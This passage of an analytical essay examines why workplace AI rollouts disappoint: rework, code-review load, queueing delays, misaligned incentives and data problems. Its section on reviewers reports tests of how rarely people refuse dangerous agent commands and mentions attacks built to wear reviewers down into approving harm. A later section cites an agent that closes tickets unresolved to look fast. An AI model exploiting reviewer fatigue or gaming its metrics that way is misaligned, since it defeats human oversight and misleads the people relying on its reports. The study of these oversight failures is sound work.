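In METR's trials, the developer who used the AI did most of the checking. In an office, a person can save time by sending out AI work and leaving the checking to whoever receives it. If the sender saves 30 minutes this way, and three colleagues each spend 20 minutes working out what the document means, the company loses half an hour, but a survey of only the sender would record a saving.

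In September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab named such output "workslop", meaning AI-generated content that looks good but lacks substance. In their survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers, 40% had received workslop in the past month, and each incident took about two hours to deal with, according to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions*. BetterUp puts the cost at \$186 a month per employee and \$9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. These figures agree only if the \$186 covers only the 40% who received workslop, which makes the average across all staff about \$75 a month.

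The hours are the recipients' own estimates, and BetterUp's figures include no comparison with the bad memos people sent before AI. BetterUp also sells coaching as the remedy. But people describe the same problem in other surveys. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, or 19%, described AI shifting work onto the recipient. One objected to colleagues who send AI-generated text with a note asking the reader to verify it.

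Rework also reduces the time saved by people who check their own AI output. In November 2025, Workday (2026) surveyed 3,200 employees who used AI at large companies, and reported that nearly 40% of the time they saved went on correcting, rewriting and verifying the output. That would still leave a net gain, but Workday says only 14% of employees consistently got a clear one. Workday blames "one-size-fits-all AI tools" and sells an alternative, so its explanation deserves less trust than its finding that people spend time fixing AI output.

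This burden is easiest to see in code review, because developers normally submit a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reads before it joins the shared code. Newman and colleagues ran their survey in July and August 2026, when developers had much better models than those in METR's first trial. Of the developers who could compare, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews than before AI-assisted coding, and 22% found it easier. Sixty percent said oversized changes had become more common, 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, and 56% said reviewing left them more mentally drained.

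Only about 9% of the developers invited to the survey gave usable answers, and people with complaints may have been more likely to reply. Even so, 47% said that descriptions lacking the necessary context had become rarer, and only 20% said they had become more common.

Reviewers used to read a trusted colleague's code less closely, but they can't do that if they don't know whether the colleague has read it. One developer told Newman and colleagues that every change now needed as much scrutiny as an intern's work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes correct code from reviewable code. A correct change can still take a long time to review if nobody explains its purpose or takes responsibility for maintaining it. The paper cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated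 code than for human-written code.

An AI reviewer can take on some of this work, but it may also create more of it. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) used project records to study open-source projects after GitHub introduced an AI reviewer in 2025. Reviews became faster for people's contributions and slower for bots'. The maintainers' total workload rose because both people and bots submitted more code, and the increase from bots lasted.

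Fatigue is harder to measure. In a survey by Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, 14% of workers who used AI said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing too much of it, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). The question covered any such experience, so 14% is fairly low. In *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a study of software professionals, some participants found reviewing and debugging AI-generated code more exhausting than writing code themselves, while others said AI made their work easier.

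### How a faster task can make a longer queue

Rework can also delay people whose own requests went smoothly. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show this with a standard result from queueing theory. If requests arrive at random at a rate $\lambda$, and each takes one clerk a time $T$, including any later rework, the average wait before the clerk starts on a request is

$$W = \frac{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[T^2]}{2\,(1-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[T])}.$$

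Because $T$ is squared, a few very long cases can raise the average wait even when most cases get shorter. Suppose eight refund requests arrive each hour and a clerk spends exactly six minutes on each. Customers wait 12 minutes on average. The shop then installs an AI agent to decide the requests. The clerk reviews each decision in four minutes, but one in twenty comes back later and takes another 30 minutes. The clerk's average work per request falls to five and a half minutes, but the average wait rises to 18 minutes.

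If the clerk's times had already varied a lot when working by hand, the agent could have shortened the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo show that when a team has more work than it can handle, AI helps only if review and expected rework together take less time than doing the task by hand. Their model also implies that a busy reviewer should check less, because each minute of checking delays everyone in the queue. Checking less may therefore be sensible, but more errors will get through when the team has the least time to fix them.

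### Reviewers who approve almost everything

Reviewers can also stop paying attention without deciding to. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that when machines take over most of an industrial process, the operators mainly watch for faults, and people are bad at watching for things that rarely happen. Operators also lose skill because they no longer do the work, and the better the automation works, the less practice they get. Yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is hardest.

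*Automation complacency* is the habit of checking a system less carefully because it usually works. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents encourage it by asking for frequent approvals while producing more material than anyone can follow. Developers who supervise a coding agent, for instance, may assume that the agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes the tests.

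Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe.

Anthropic therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If reviewers in the \$6 example caught only 13.6% of errors, reviewed delegation would cost almost \$12 a request.

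Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had a reason to want people to do badly. The testers were also working in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. People did much better in an experiment without this commercial interest, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). When participants had to approve actions one at a time, they allowed 40% of the requests in which the agent overreached (96 of 238), which is still poor for a safeguard.

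People pay more attention to some decisions than to others. Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans presented for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. Attackers may also learn to exploit the habit of approving. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions Google DeepMind's work anticipating attacks designed to wear reviewers down until they approve a harmful action.

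### Estimating the burden from a purchasing log

Ideally, a company would know its oversight burden before it installs an agent. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) proposes estimating it from records of how staff already do the work. The paper uses a public log of purchasing at a multinational company, with 251,734 cases and almost 1.6 million events, such as creating an order item, recording a delivery and paying an invoice.

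For each situation in the log, they counted what happened next. Their rule sends a decision to a person if the situation is rare, if a lot of money is involved, or if the next step is hard to predict. They measure unpredictability by *entropy*, in bits. Two bits is the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely next steps. The expected cost of a case is then

$$C = c_A\,\mathbb{E}[T] + (c_H-c_A)\,\mathbb{E}[N],$$

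where $T$ is the number of decisions in the case, $N$ is the number that go to a person, and $c_A$ and $c_H$ are the costs of an automated and a human decision. A second version of the formula adds a penalty for each error the agent makes alone.

With the limit at two bits, 72% of decisions qualified for automation, but only 50% of cases could run from start to finish without a person. At 1.5 bits, the shares fell to 53% and 7%. A company that counted automated decisions could badly overestimate how many purchases it could automate completely.

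Pal and Bhattacharya then tested a simulated agent on the most recent fifth of the cases. The agent always took the step that had been most common in the earlier records.

| Entropy limit | Human decisions per case | Cases without an agent error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 55.6% |
| 2.0 bits | 2.26 | 49.6% |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 45.2% |

Moving from the strictest limit to the loosest cuts human decisions by 1.12 per case but adds about ten failures per hundred cases. If a human decision costs \$2 more than an automated one, the company saves \$224 per hundred cases. The loosest limit is then worthwhile only if a failed case costs less than about \$22.

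These percentages don't predict how well a real agent would do. The simulated agent wasn't a language model and couldn't read the invoices. With the two-bit limit, it matched the log on only 64% of the decisions it made alone. The test also counts any departure from the log as an error, though some may be harmless, and counts every decision made by a person as correct. The method is more useful for finding decisions that are hard to predict. In this log, many of the least predictable ones involved changes to approvals, prices and delivery terms, and a company could look at those first.

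### Better models and rarer errors

Oversight burden may be partly temporary, since an agent that rarely makes mistakes needs little checking. In the \$6 example, unreviewed delegation becomes cheaper than the clerk once the error rate falls below about 9%, and the shop can then stop reviewing. The change between METR's two trials also suggests that better tools can turn a loss of time into a saving within a year.

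If a missed error could lead to a lawsuit or a leaked database, a company will probably keep checking long after errors become rare, and the remaining errors may be harder to find. Suppose a clerk reviews 1,000 decisions by an AI agent, of which 120 are wrong, and catches 90% of the errors. Twelve get through. A better agent makes only 40 errors, but they are subtler and the clerk has grown used to approving, so the clerk catches only 60%. Sixteen get through, although the agent makes a third as many errors. If the clerk caught 80% instead, only eight would get through, so the outcome depends on how quickly the clerk's detection rate falls as the agent improves.

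Anthropic's test offers some evidence that the errors an automated check misses are also harder for people to catch. The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions. Human testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 6 of the 116 that it missed, or 5%. Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

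An automated check this good could remove much of the routine approval work, and it costs far less than paying a clerk to check. But a company can't assume that a person will catch the errors it misses. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems, but the errors left to find are rare, and people are worst at noticing those.

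## Incentives of executives, vendors, managers and employees

In the \$6 example, the refund agent costs the shop more than a clerk does, with or without review. A manager who installs it expecting to save money has made an honest mistake, and seeing the real figures should be enough to end the rollout. But if head office praises teams that use AI, the manager has a misaligned incentive and may want the agent even knowing that it loses money for the organisation.

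Outsiders can seldom find out what a manager would have done with better information, but they can sometimes see what the manager does after seeing the bad figures.

### Who pays for an error

When a manager wants an AI agent that loses the shop money, the shop has a principal-agent problem in which the delegate is a person or department rather than an AI system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the standard account of this problem to Michael Jensen and William Meckling, who in 1976 described a principal that gives a delegate some authority to act on its behalf. If the two have different interests or information, three costs follow. The principal spends money on monitoring, the delegate spends money on showing that it can be trusted, and some of the delegate's decisions still turn out worse for the principal than its own would have.

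Suppose the shop's customer service department installs the agent and doesn't review its decisions. Each request now costs the department \$0.50 instead of \$6. The agent's errors cost an average of \$7.20 a request, but the finance department pays for them. Customer service reports a saving of \$5.50 a request, while the shop loses \$1.70 a request overall.

In the notation of the break-even condition, a department that pays a share $s$ of the losses from errors gains from unreviewed delegation when

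$$a + s\,e\,L < h,$$

but the shop gains only when $a + eL < h$. With these figures, customer service would go ahead as long as it paid for less than 76% of the losses.

A split like this can also block a good rollout. If each error cost \$10 instead of \$60, the agent would save the shop \$4.30 a request. A legal department that takes the blame for errors and gets none of the saving would still have a reason to veto the rollout.

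The shop could audit a sample of refunds, or customer service could promise to cover the first \$10,000 of losses. Neither would fully solve the problem, because finance sees only the refund bill and can't tell whether a rise came from the agent, a careless clerk or a bad batch of products. Economists call this hidden action. When the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer bears the loss, which may not show up in any department's budget.

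### Executives who announce early

Boards and investors can react to an AI announcement immediately, but they may wait years for the results. An executive can therefore gain from announcing an AI plan, or related job cuts, before anyone knows whether the AI works. Doing nothing can also feel dangerous. In a survey by WRITER (2026), a company that sells AI agents, 64% of chief executives feared losing their jobs if they failed to lead their organisation through the change to AI.

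The same survey produced the finding that 75% of executives call their AI strategy "for show". WRITER's press release gives a longer wording, "more for show than for actual internal guidance". An executive could agree with that because the strategy is a glossy document for investors and the staff work from a different plan, so agreeing isn't an admission that the rollouts themselves are for show.

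WRITER and the research agency Workplace Intelligence surveyed 1,200 executives and 1,200 employees in December 2025 and January 2026. The press release and the report's web page, WRITER's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026), differ on which countries the survey covered. The web page gives the share of frightened chief executives as 61%. Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study* advertises the project with a testimonial praising the agency's ability to "plug into the zeitgeist". The survey is reasonable evidence that many executives think their company's strategy lacks substance, but the 75% figure deserves little weight.

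Evidence on job cuts is more plentiful but inconsistent. The Return on AI Institute surveyed 1,006 senior executives, and HRTech Cube's *Study* reports that only 2% of their organisations had made large cuts tied to AI they had already put in place. Nearly 90% had reduced or frozen hiring because they expected gains later. Yet the Atlanta Fed (2026), part of the US central bank, found little evidence in 603 responses from financial executives that firms had seen or expected near-term job losses from AI. The institute's report recommends training, which its partner Scaled Agile sells, whereas the Atlanta Fed has nothing to sell. A hiring freeze can still be sensible, because a company can end it quickly if the expected gains don't come.

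Many executives have been too optimistic. According to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later. Survey answers don't impress investors, so most of those who predicted cuts probably believed their forecast. In 2026, the share expecting cuts in the coming year rose to 39%. The models had also improved a great deal by then, so the increase doesn't necessarily show a failure to learn.

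Gartner (2026) reports the result that best fits misaligned incentives. In the third quarter of 2025, it surveyed 350 executives at large companies that were using or piloting AI agents or other automation. About 80% reported workforce reductions, and the rate was nearly the same whether or not the technology had paid off. Gartner's Helen Poitevin says many chief executives use layoffs to show quick returns from AI. But companies also cut jobs because sales fall or they hired too many people, and those cuts wouldn't depend on returns from AI either.

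Some companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, a practice known as "AI washing". In a Resume.org survey of 1,000 hiring managers, 59% said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than money trouble, according to NJBIA, a New Jersey business association. Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?* reports that only 9% said AI had fully replaced certain roles. If a company cuts 200 jobs to save money, credits AI, and rehires 100 people when sales recover, this will look like a failed rollout even if the company never rolled out AI.

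Company disclosures show similar behaviour. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) examined listed Chinese firms that had talked a lot about AI but invested relatively little in it before ChatGPT's release. After the release, compared with other firms in their industries, they talked about AI even more and invested less.

It is less clear that investors reward any of this. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) cites early reports that share prices rose after layoffs, but also a later study in which 56% of companies that announced cuts saw their shares fall over the following months. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the rest of the market did. Executives still have an incentive to announce cuts if they believe the announcement will help, but that belief may be fading. Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (August 2026) described talk about AI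 and layoffs as increasingly risky, citing a poll in which 61% of US adults thought AI would mean fewer economic opportunities for most people.

### Regret and rehiring

Many employers who have cut jobs for AI have second thoughts, though fewer than headlines suggest. *AI-led layoffs* (2026) is a survey of 600 HR professionals who had made layoffs in the previous year, published by Careerminds, a company that sells career help for laid-off workers. Nine in ten would do something differently, but more than half of those would make only selective changes, such as cutting different roles. Only 12% said the layoffs had caused more problems than they solved. Careerminds also claims that 75% of organisations found the cuts cost more than they saved, but in its own figures 31% lost money and 42% broke even.

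In the same survey, 33% of companies had refilled between a quarter and a half of the roles they had cut, and 36% had refilled more than half. If every company had cut the same number of jobs, at least 26% of all the cut roles would have been refilled.

In a later survey of workers by the talent assessment company SHL, nearly 20% of US workers whom AI had replaced said their old employer had asked them back, according to Joshua Hong's Fortune article *'AI rebounding'* (2026). SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) wrongly describes this as nearly one in five of all the American workers in the sample, which would imply about 30 million people nationally. One firm that tracks layoffs counted only 49,135 layoffs that employers had attributed to AI in the first months of 2026, according to Angelo's *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (2026). SHL surveyed only people with jobs, so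 it missed anyone still out of work.

The research company Forrester says 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI, and forecasts that they will quietly reverse half of those layoffs by hiring offshore or at lower pay (Stan, 2026, *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*).

Rehiring after job cuts is consistent with an honest mistake. In the Careerminds survey, 54% of respondents said a clearer understanding of AI's capabilities would have led to better decisions, and the most common disappointment was that the technology needed more human oversight than expected. But rehiring doesn't rule out a misaligned incentive, because an executive who has already won praise for a cut loses little by quietly reversing it.

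### Vendors

A vendor that charges per seat earns as much from an unused licence as from one that saves an hour a day, at least until the customer decides whether to renew. A vendor that charges by usage earns from every *token* (a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes), including those in failed attempts. If the refund agent needs three tries to decide a request, the vendor earns about three times as much.

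Usage pricing also creates a conflict within the customer's organisation. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a firm that pays for each use of AI while its workers pay nothing. In the model, the level of use that is best for workers generally differs from the level that is best for the firm. One remedy the paper considers is making workers bear part of the cost, though this could also discourage useful experiments.

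The shop could pay its vendor for each resolved request instead. That works only if "resolved" means the customer got the right answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an AI agent that is supposed to resolve tickets quickly but closes them unresolved.

Nobody seems to have measured how many rollouts fail because of how vendors charge. There is better evidence that vendors oversell. Gartner, for example, estimated that very few of the companies selling agents had a real one. Customers who cancel bad products limit how long vendors can oversell, but a vendor can sell many licences before the first renewal.

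### Usage targets

Companies often judge managers by how many of their staff use AI, and staff can raise that number without doing anything useful. The best evidence is *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of a large medical-device company in China. In March 2025 the company gave about 5,000 employees an assistant that could search its technical documents and customer records. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The chief executive's office then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month, and fined people who repeatedly fell short about 2% of their monthly pay.

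By the end of June, 59% had used the assistant, so the target got people to try it. But among active users, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries in a month and 95% submitted no more than 220. Activity more than doubled in the last working days of the month. Gong and colleagues, who had the text of every query, found that 31% were exact repeats or unrelated to work.

The company halved the target in July after staff complained that meeting it took too much time. It announced the change in an unclear memo, so some branches switched at once, others switched later, and 15 kept the old target for the rest of the year. Gong and colleagues used these differences to compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The lower target cut queries by about 29 per employee, of which 26 were repeated or off-task, and hardly changed the number of useful queries.

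Monthly sales rose by 7% among more than 500 sales staff. That gain is surprisingly large, because even if each of the 29 queries had taken five minutes, dropping them would have freed less than two and a half hours a month, or about 1.5% of working time. The old target may have done extra damage by making people catch up at the end of the month, when they could have been closing sales. But the sales data come from only eight branches, and the uncertainty range for the gain is roughly 1% to 13%, so the sales result is much less secure than the result for queries.

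An employee who pastes in the same question 50 times knows it doesn't help the company, so the incentive is clearly misaligned. The chief executive's office seems to have made an honest mistake, since it lowered the target when it heard about the problem.

Technology companies have had similar trouble with "tokenmaxxing", or running up AI usage for its own sake. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week and tracked their tokens on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder, citing the Financial Times. Employees ran trivial tasks to climb the rankings, Fortune (2026) reported in May. Amazon said the numbers didn't count in performance reviews, but one employee said managers looked at them anyway. At Meta, an employee built an unofficial leaderboard for fun and took it down when its data leaked, Fortune (2026) reported in April. Meta had told staff that "AI-driven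 impact" would be a core expectation in 2026. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, describes developers at Microsoft and Salesforce wasting tokens as well. These accounts show that some staff at several large companies game usage counts, but not how many do.

### Employees who offload, hide or resist

An employee who hands a tedious task to AI saves effort immediately, but someone else often has to deal with the mistakes. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) shows how this distorts delegation. If avoiding a dull refund is worth \$2 to a clerk, the clerk may give it to an AI agent even when doing so loses the shop an average of \$1.50. Workslop similarly saves effort for the employee who sends it and creates work for the colleagues who receive it.

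Employees also have reasons to hide AI use that works. A clerk who admits to finishing six hours of work in four may get two more hours of work, or see a colleague lose their job. *Employees are using AI at work but hiding it from their bosses* (Braun, 2025) reports that nearly a third of workers kept their AI use secret from their employer that year, some to keep an advantage over their peers. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) cites research in which people's reports of their own AI use were up to 40% lower than their reports of other people's. Some of that difference could come from people overestimating how much their colleagues use AI.

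In *The Fabricated Front*, Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) used an AI model to classify 1,250 interviews with workers about AI. They looked for cases in which AI made it hard to see how much effort a piece of work had taken. In 82% of these cases the workers created or allowed the confusion, and in under 6% they tried to prevent it. One software developer "had AI do all the work" while appearing to lead the project. People were much more careful about work they might have to defend. For example, one scientist checked every reference in an application because experts would read it. The participants came from crowdwork websites, so they may not be typical employees.

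Kurtuy (2026) reports in *47% of Workers Use AI to Finish Work Early* that 47% of 1,000 US workers surveyed by a CV-writing company said they used AI to finish early and spent the time on themselves. Staff don't deliberately hide all of that time, and their managers may never have asked about it. BCG (2026) found that 42% of frontline employees who regularly used AI said it saved them at least a full workday a week, while 66% got little or no guidance on what to do with the time.

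Open resistance is harder to measure, partly because surveys define it loosely. WRITER says 29% of employees admit to "sabotaging" their company's AI strategy, but its examples include using unapproved AI tools, and someone who pays for a better chatbot than the company's isn't resisting AI. Omni Calculator asked 918 employed adults a narrower question in 2026, and 26% said they had avoided or refused AI without telling their manager or team. The most common reasons were pride in their own work (39%) and distrust of AI's accuracy (33%). Few mentioned fear. An employee who avoids a tool because it makes mistakes may be protecting the company, so a good part of this resistance doesn't come from misaligned incentives.

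Job cuts probably make resistance worse. Researchers who analysed millions of employee reviews wrote in Fortune in August 2026 that layoffs damage employees' attitudes to AI, and that those attitudes are among the strongest predictors of whether a firm gets productivity gains from it. Executives who cut jobs to show early returns could therefore reduce the gains their firms get later.

### Reviewers

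Suppose a clerk needs five minutes to check one of the agent's refund decisions properly, but the manager expects 20 checks an hour. A careful clerk completes 12 an hour and misses the target every day. Most clerks will learn to skim, because skimming lets them meet the target and gets them into trouble only if somebody traces an error back to their review. The manager can still tell the board that a person reviews every refund, and can blame that person when one goes wrong.

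If clerks are blamed heavily enough for errors, they may instead redo every request from scratch. The shop then concludes that the agent saves no time, although it might have saved quite a lot with a sensible review policy.

There is little direct evidence on how often companies put reviewers in this position. Almost half of the developers in Newman and colleagues' survey said they more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, which fits the first case. In theoretical work by Susan Athey and colleagues, which *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) draws on, people make less effort to find relevant information when an AI system usually makes the decision. By the same reasoning, a clerk whose objections rarely change anything has little reason to look for problems.

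### Hidden successes and the bias in the record

Executives, vendors and managers mostly gain from reporting good news, which suggests that AI rollouts have gone worse than publicly reported. An AI optimist could reply that incentives also hide successes. Workers conceal their gains, and a firm that has found a profitable use of AI has good reason to keep it from competitors.

There is good evidence that workers hide how much AI helps them. Even among those who benefit most from AI, 36% do so, according to Glean, which sells AI software to companies. They are mostly hiding evidence of what AI can do. If an employee saves time with AI and keeps that time for themselves, the company gains nothing, and its accounts correctly show no gain. The accounts are misleading only if someone concludes from them that the AI couldn't do the work. Sometimes, though, the employee uses the time to clear a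 backlog without mentioning AI, and the company credits the resulting gain to something else.

The argument that firms keep their successes secret is weaker. A firm might hide how its system works, but its executives have little reason to hide the gain in a confidential survey by economists. Yet most executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported no effect on productivity. The Return on AI Institute's results also suggest that firms disclose their successes. Among organisations that formally report AI's value to boards or investors, 85% said they achieved high value, compared with 15% of those that don't measure or report it. The institute concludes that measurement drives value, but it is at least as likely that executives report AI's value when the results are good.

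The published record probably overstates how much organisations have gained from AI. It probably also understates what AI can do, because the failures include projects that companies started for show and time savings that employees kept for themselves. Vendors such as WRITER and Careerminds complicate this by publicising other companies' failures when they sell the remedy. Nobody has measured either bias, and doing so would take records as detailed as the query logs that Gong and colleagues had. Anyone who judged the assistant in those logs by its usefulness per query in the spring of 2025 would have underrated it, because nearly a third of the queries weren't meant to be useful.

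## Data, workflow and the claim that the model was not at fault

Projects started for show can make an AI system look worse than it is. Many consultants and executives go further, arguing that the AI is rarely the reason a rollout fails. The British Chambers of Commerce's essay collection *AI Adoption Superpower Book* (2026) includes chapters titled "The real AI challenge is not technology. It is change" and "AI Adoption is an operations problem, not a technology problem".

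The argument usually goes like this:

1. AI pilots stall because the company's data is scattered, its old systems don't connect, nobody has agreed what the project is for, and the work around the AI hasn't changed.
2. These are all features of the company.
3. So the model didn't cause the failure.

Pilots clearly run into data and workflow problems, although the surveys on them are weaker than people who cite them suggest. It is less clear that the model is not at fault when the problem lies in the company, because a messy database may stop an AI agent without stopping a person.

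### What businesses say holds them back

The UK government surveys businesses about AI adoption. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), published in October, reports the second wave of the survey. It draws on telephone interviews with a representative sample of 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026, and on longer interviews with 50 of them. For the first wave, *AI Adoption Research* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked 3,500 businesses in spring 2025 what had prevented them from adopting AI. Businesses could name several barriers, and then rated how significant each one was.

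| Barrier (2025 wave) | Businesses naming it | Of those, rated it significant | Both, as a share of all businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use identified | 71% | 62% | 44% |
| Limited AI skills or knowledge | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Lack of tools or platforms | 48% | 64% | 31% |
| Too complex to integrate and scale | 29% | 70% | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | 18% |
| Missing or unstructured data | 21% | 70% | 15% |

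DSIT calls ethical concerns the most significant barrier, but that is true only among the businesses that named them. Data problems, the main cause cited by people who say the model was not at fault, are at the bottom of this list.

The survey also asked why businesses don't adopt AI, which is a different question from why pilots fail. Four in five of the businesses neither used AI nor planned to, so they had no pilot to describe.

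DSIT's list has no entry for AI that is inaccurate or not good enough. A business with that complaint would presumably have had to choose "other", as 5% did. Baslandze and colleagues did include such an option when they asked US financial executives why their firms hadn't invested in AI, and it was the most common answer, with 42% considering the technology too immature. In the same survey, 36% said their workforce was untrained, 33% were uncertain what AI could do, and only 11% said they had no data. Executives whose firms haven't invested in AI may be wrong about how good it is, but they clearly don't all think the problem lies with their own company.

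Survey results also depend on how the question is asked. In figures from the UK's statistics office, 41% of businesses reported no barriers, according to The Next Web (2026), compared with about 5% in DSIT's survey. Vendors that run surveys can also have a commercial interest in the results. Milburn (2026), in *AI initiatives in UK businesses*, describes a poll of 500 senior decision-makers that Snowflake, which sells software for storing and combining company data, ran with YouGov. The barriers reported included a lack of skilled staff, poor data quality and organisational silos.

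### The "Deployment Wall"

Costa (2026), in *The Deployment Wall*, makes the fullest case that models aren't to blame. Costa describes six stages that a project must pass through: choosing a model, connecting it to company systems, setting up governance, redesigning the work, getting people to use it, and turning that use into business value. Most projects, Costa argues, fail after the first stage because of friction over data, access rights, security, governance, change management or cost. Costa has led this kind of deployment work and works for HCLTech, a technology services firm, so the paper draws on experience but also recommends the sort of thing HCLTech sells. Costa presents the paper as a conceptual framework, and several of its charts are illustrations rather than measurements.

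Costa says the six stages "mechanically" reproduce the small share of pilots that succeed. If 60% of projects pass each stage, 4.7% pass all six, which is close to the 5% in the Project NANDA report. But nobody has measured the six pass rates, and one could choose them to produce any total, so the match isn't evidence. The calculation also doesn't show that the result would be the same however capable the model was. A more reliable model is easier for a risk committee to approve, and staff are more likely to keep using it. If that raised the pass rates for governance, use and business value from 60% to 80% each, the share of projects that succeed would rise from 4.7% to 11%.

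Costa also argues that the leading models score within a fraction of a point of one another on most public benchmarks, so the choice of model can't explain why some companies succeed and others don't. Models differ much more than that on simulated office work such as ORGWorld's. Even if they were identical, they could share a weakness that makes rollouts fail. If every car on sale stalled in 30 centimetres of water, differences in the roads would explain which drivers got stuck, but a better car would still get more people home.

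The most interesting evidence in the paper is how AI developers spend their money. Google, for example, has a \$750 million fund for partners who help customers deploy its models, and an Anthropic alliance comes with about 15,000 certified consultants. Costa reasons that if customers needed smarter models, the developers would just ship them. This suggests that deployment is a bottleneck today, but it doesn't show why. A company that hires a competent accountant doesn't normally need a team of engineers to connect the accountant to the business, so the consultants may be supplying context that the model can't yet gather itself.

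Costa cites the NANDA report for the claim that companies' approach, not model quality, separates success from failure. (The paper also gives NANDA's sample as 150 interviews and about 350 survey responses, more than twice the numbers in the report.) But NANDA's main complaint was that AI tools don't remember or learn. This is a fault in the tools but may not be one in the model, because developers can build memory around a model through notes or a database. A system can therefore fail because of how its developer built it, even if the model was not at fault.

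### The new-hire test

One way to check whether a feature of the company explains a failure is to ask how a competent new employee would do in the agent's place. The refund shop has three versions of its refund policy, a separate system for parcel records, and an unwritten rule that dented boxes from one supplier always count as damaged. A new clerk would make some mistakes in the first week, ask a colleague which policy applies, learn where the parcel records are, and be doing the job properly within about a month. If the agent can't do the same, its own limits are partly responsible for the failure blamed on the shop's "poor data".

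Remembering the answers matters as much as asking. Suppose the shop has 40 unwritten rules, and a colleague needs five minutes to explain each one. A clerk who asks about each rule once uses 200 minutes of colleagues' time. If 50 of the day's 1,000 requests depend on an unwritten rule, an agent that asks but forgets the answers uses 250 minutes every day, and an agent that never asks could get up to 50 requests wrong. An agent that keeps good notes would need about as much help as the clerk, and the shop wouldn't have to tidy its files first.

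The usual explanations for stalled pilots come out differently on this test:

- Scattered data often turns out to be partly the agent's problem. One construction business told DSIT that it had "too many various systems that don't all link together", so AI couldn't get a true picture of the company. Its managers presumably get one by looking in several places.
- An old system may have no connection for other software, but a clerk can read the screen and type. An agent that used the screen as reliably as the clerk wouldn't need the connection either.
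- Unclear goals are mostly the company's problem. A clerk can ask which policy applies, but if head office hasn't decided whether it wants faster refunds or fewer of them, no employee can settle that.
- An unchanged workflow can be either. If the supervisor who has always countersigned payments can't keep up, a fast new clerk would get stuck as well. If the shop added the countersignature because it doesn't trust the agent, the delay comes from the agent's reliability.

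This test also changes how to read "no use identified", the most common barrier in DSIT's survey. A mid-sized retailer said it was hard to visualise a real use for AI in a shop, but it would probably have little trouble finding work for another competent person, who could stack shelves and serve customers.

Forrester blames companies' lack of readiness but comes close to conceding that the agents are part of the problem. More than half of enterprises report a sprawl of poorly controlled agents even after adopting a standard risk framework, because, Forrester says, "a policy document can't control an autonomous, tool-invoking system". Companies rely heavily on policy documents to control their employees, so if the same documents work less well on agents, something about the agents is different. Forrester also describes a "trust tax", the cost of logging every autonomous action so that the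 company can defend it to an auditor, which it says is currently too high. Some of that cost comes from regulation and would apply to anyone, but some of it exists because nobody can yet assume that the agent acted sensibly.

The test is fair only if the agent and the clerk have the same access. A clerk can phone the warehouse, but the shop may never have given the agent a way to contact anyone. To see how much access matters, the shop could give one new clerk normal access and another only the documents, logins and message channels that the agent had.

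| Clerk with the agent's access | Clerk with normal access | Likely reason the agent failed |
|---|---|---|
| Copes | Copes | A limit of the agent |
| Fails | Copes | Access or context the shop didn't give it |
| Fails | Fails | A problem in the shop that would stop anyone |

Both clerks should also get the same training as the agent. Companies spend weeks training new employees but expect an agent to manage with a two-page prompt.

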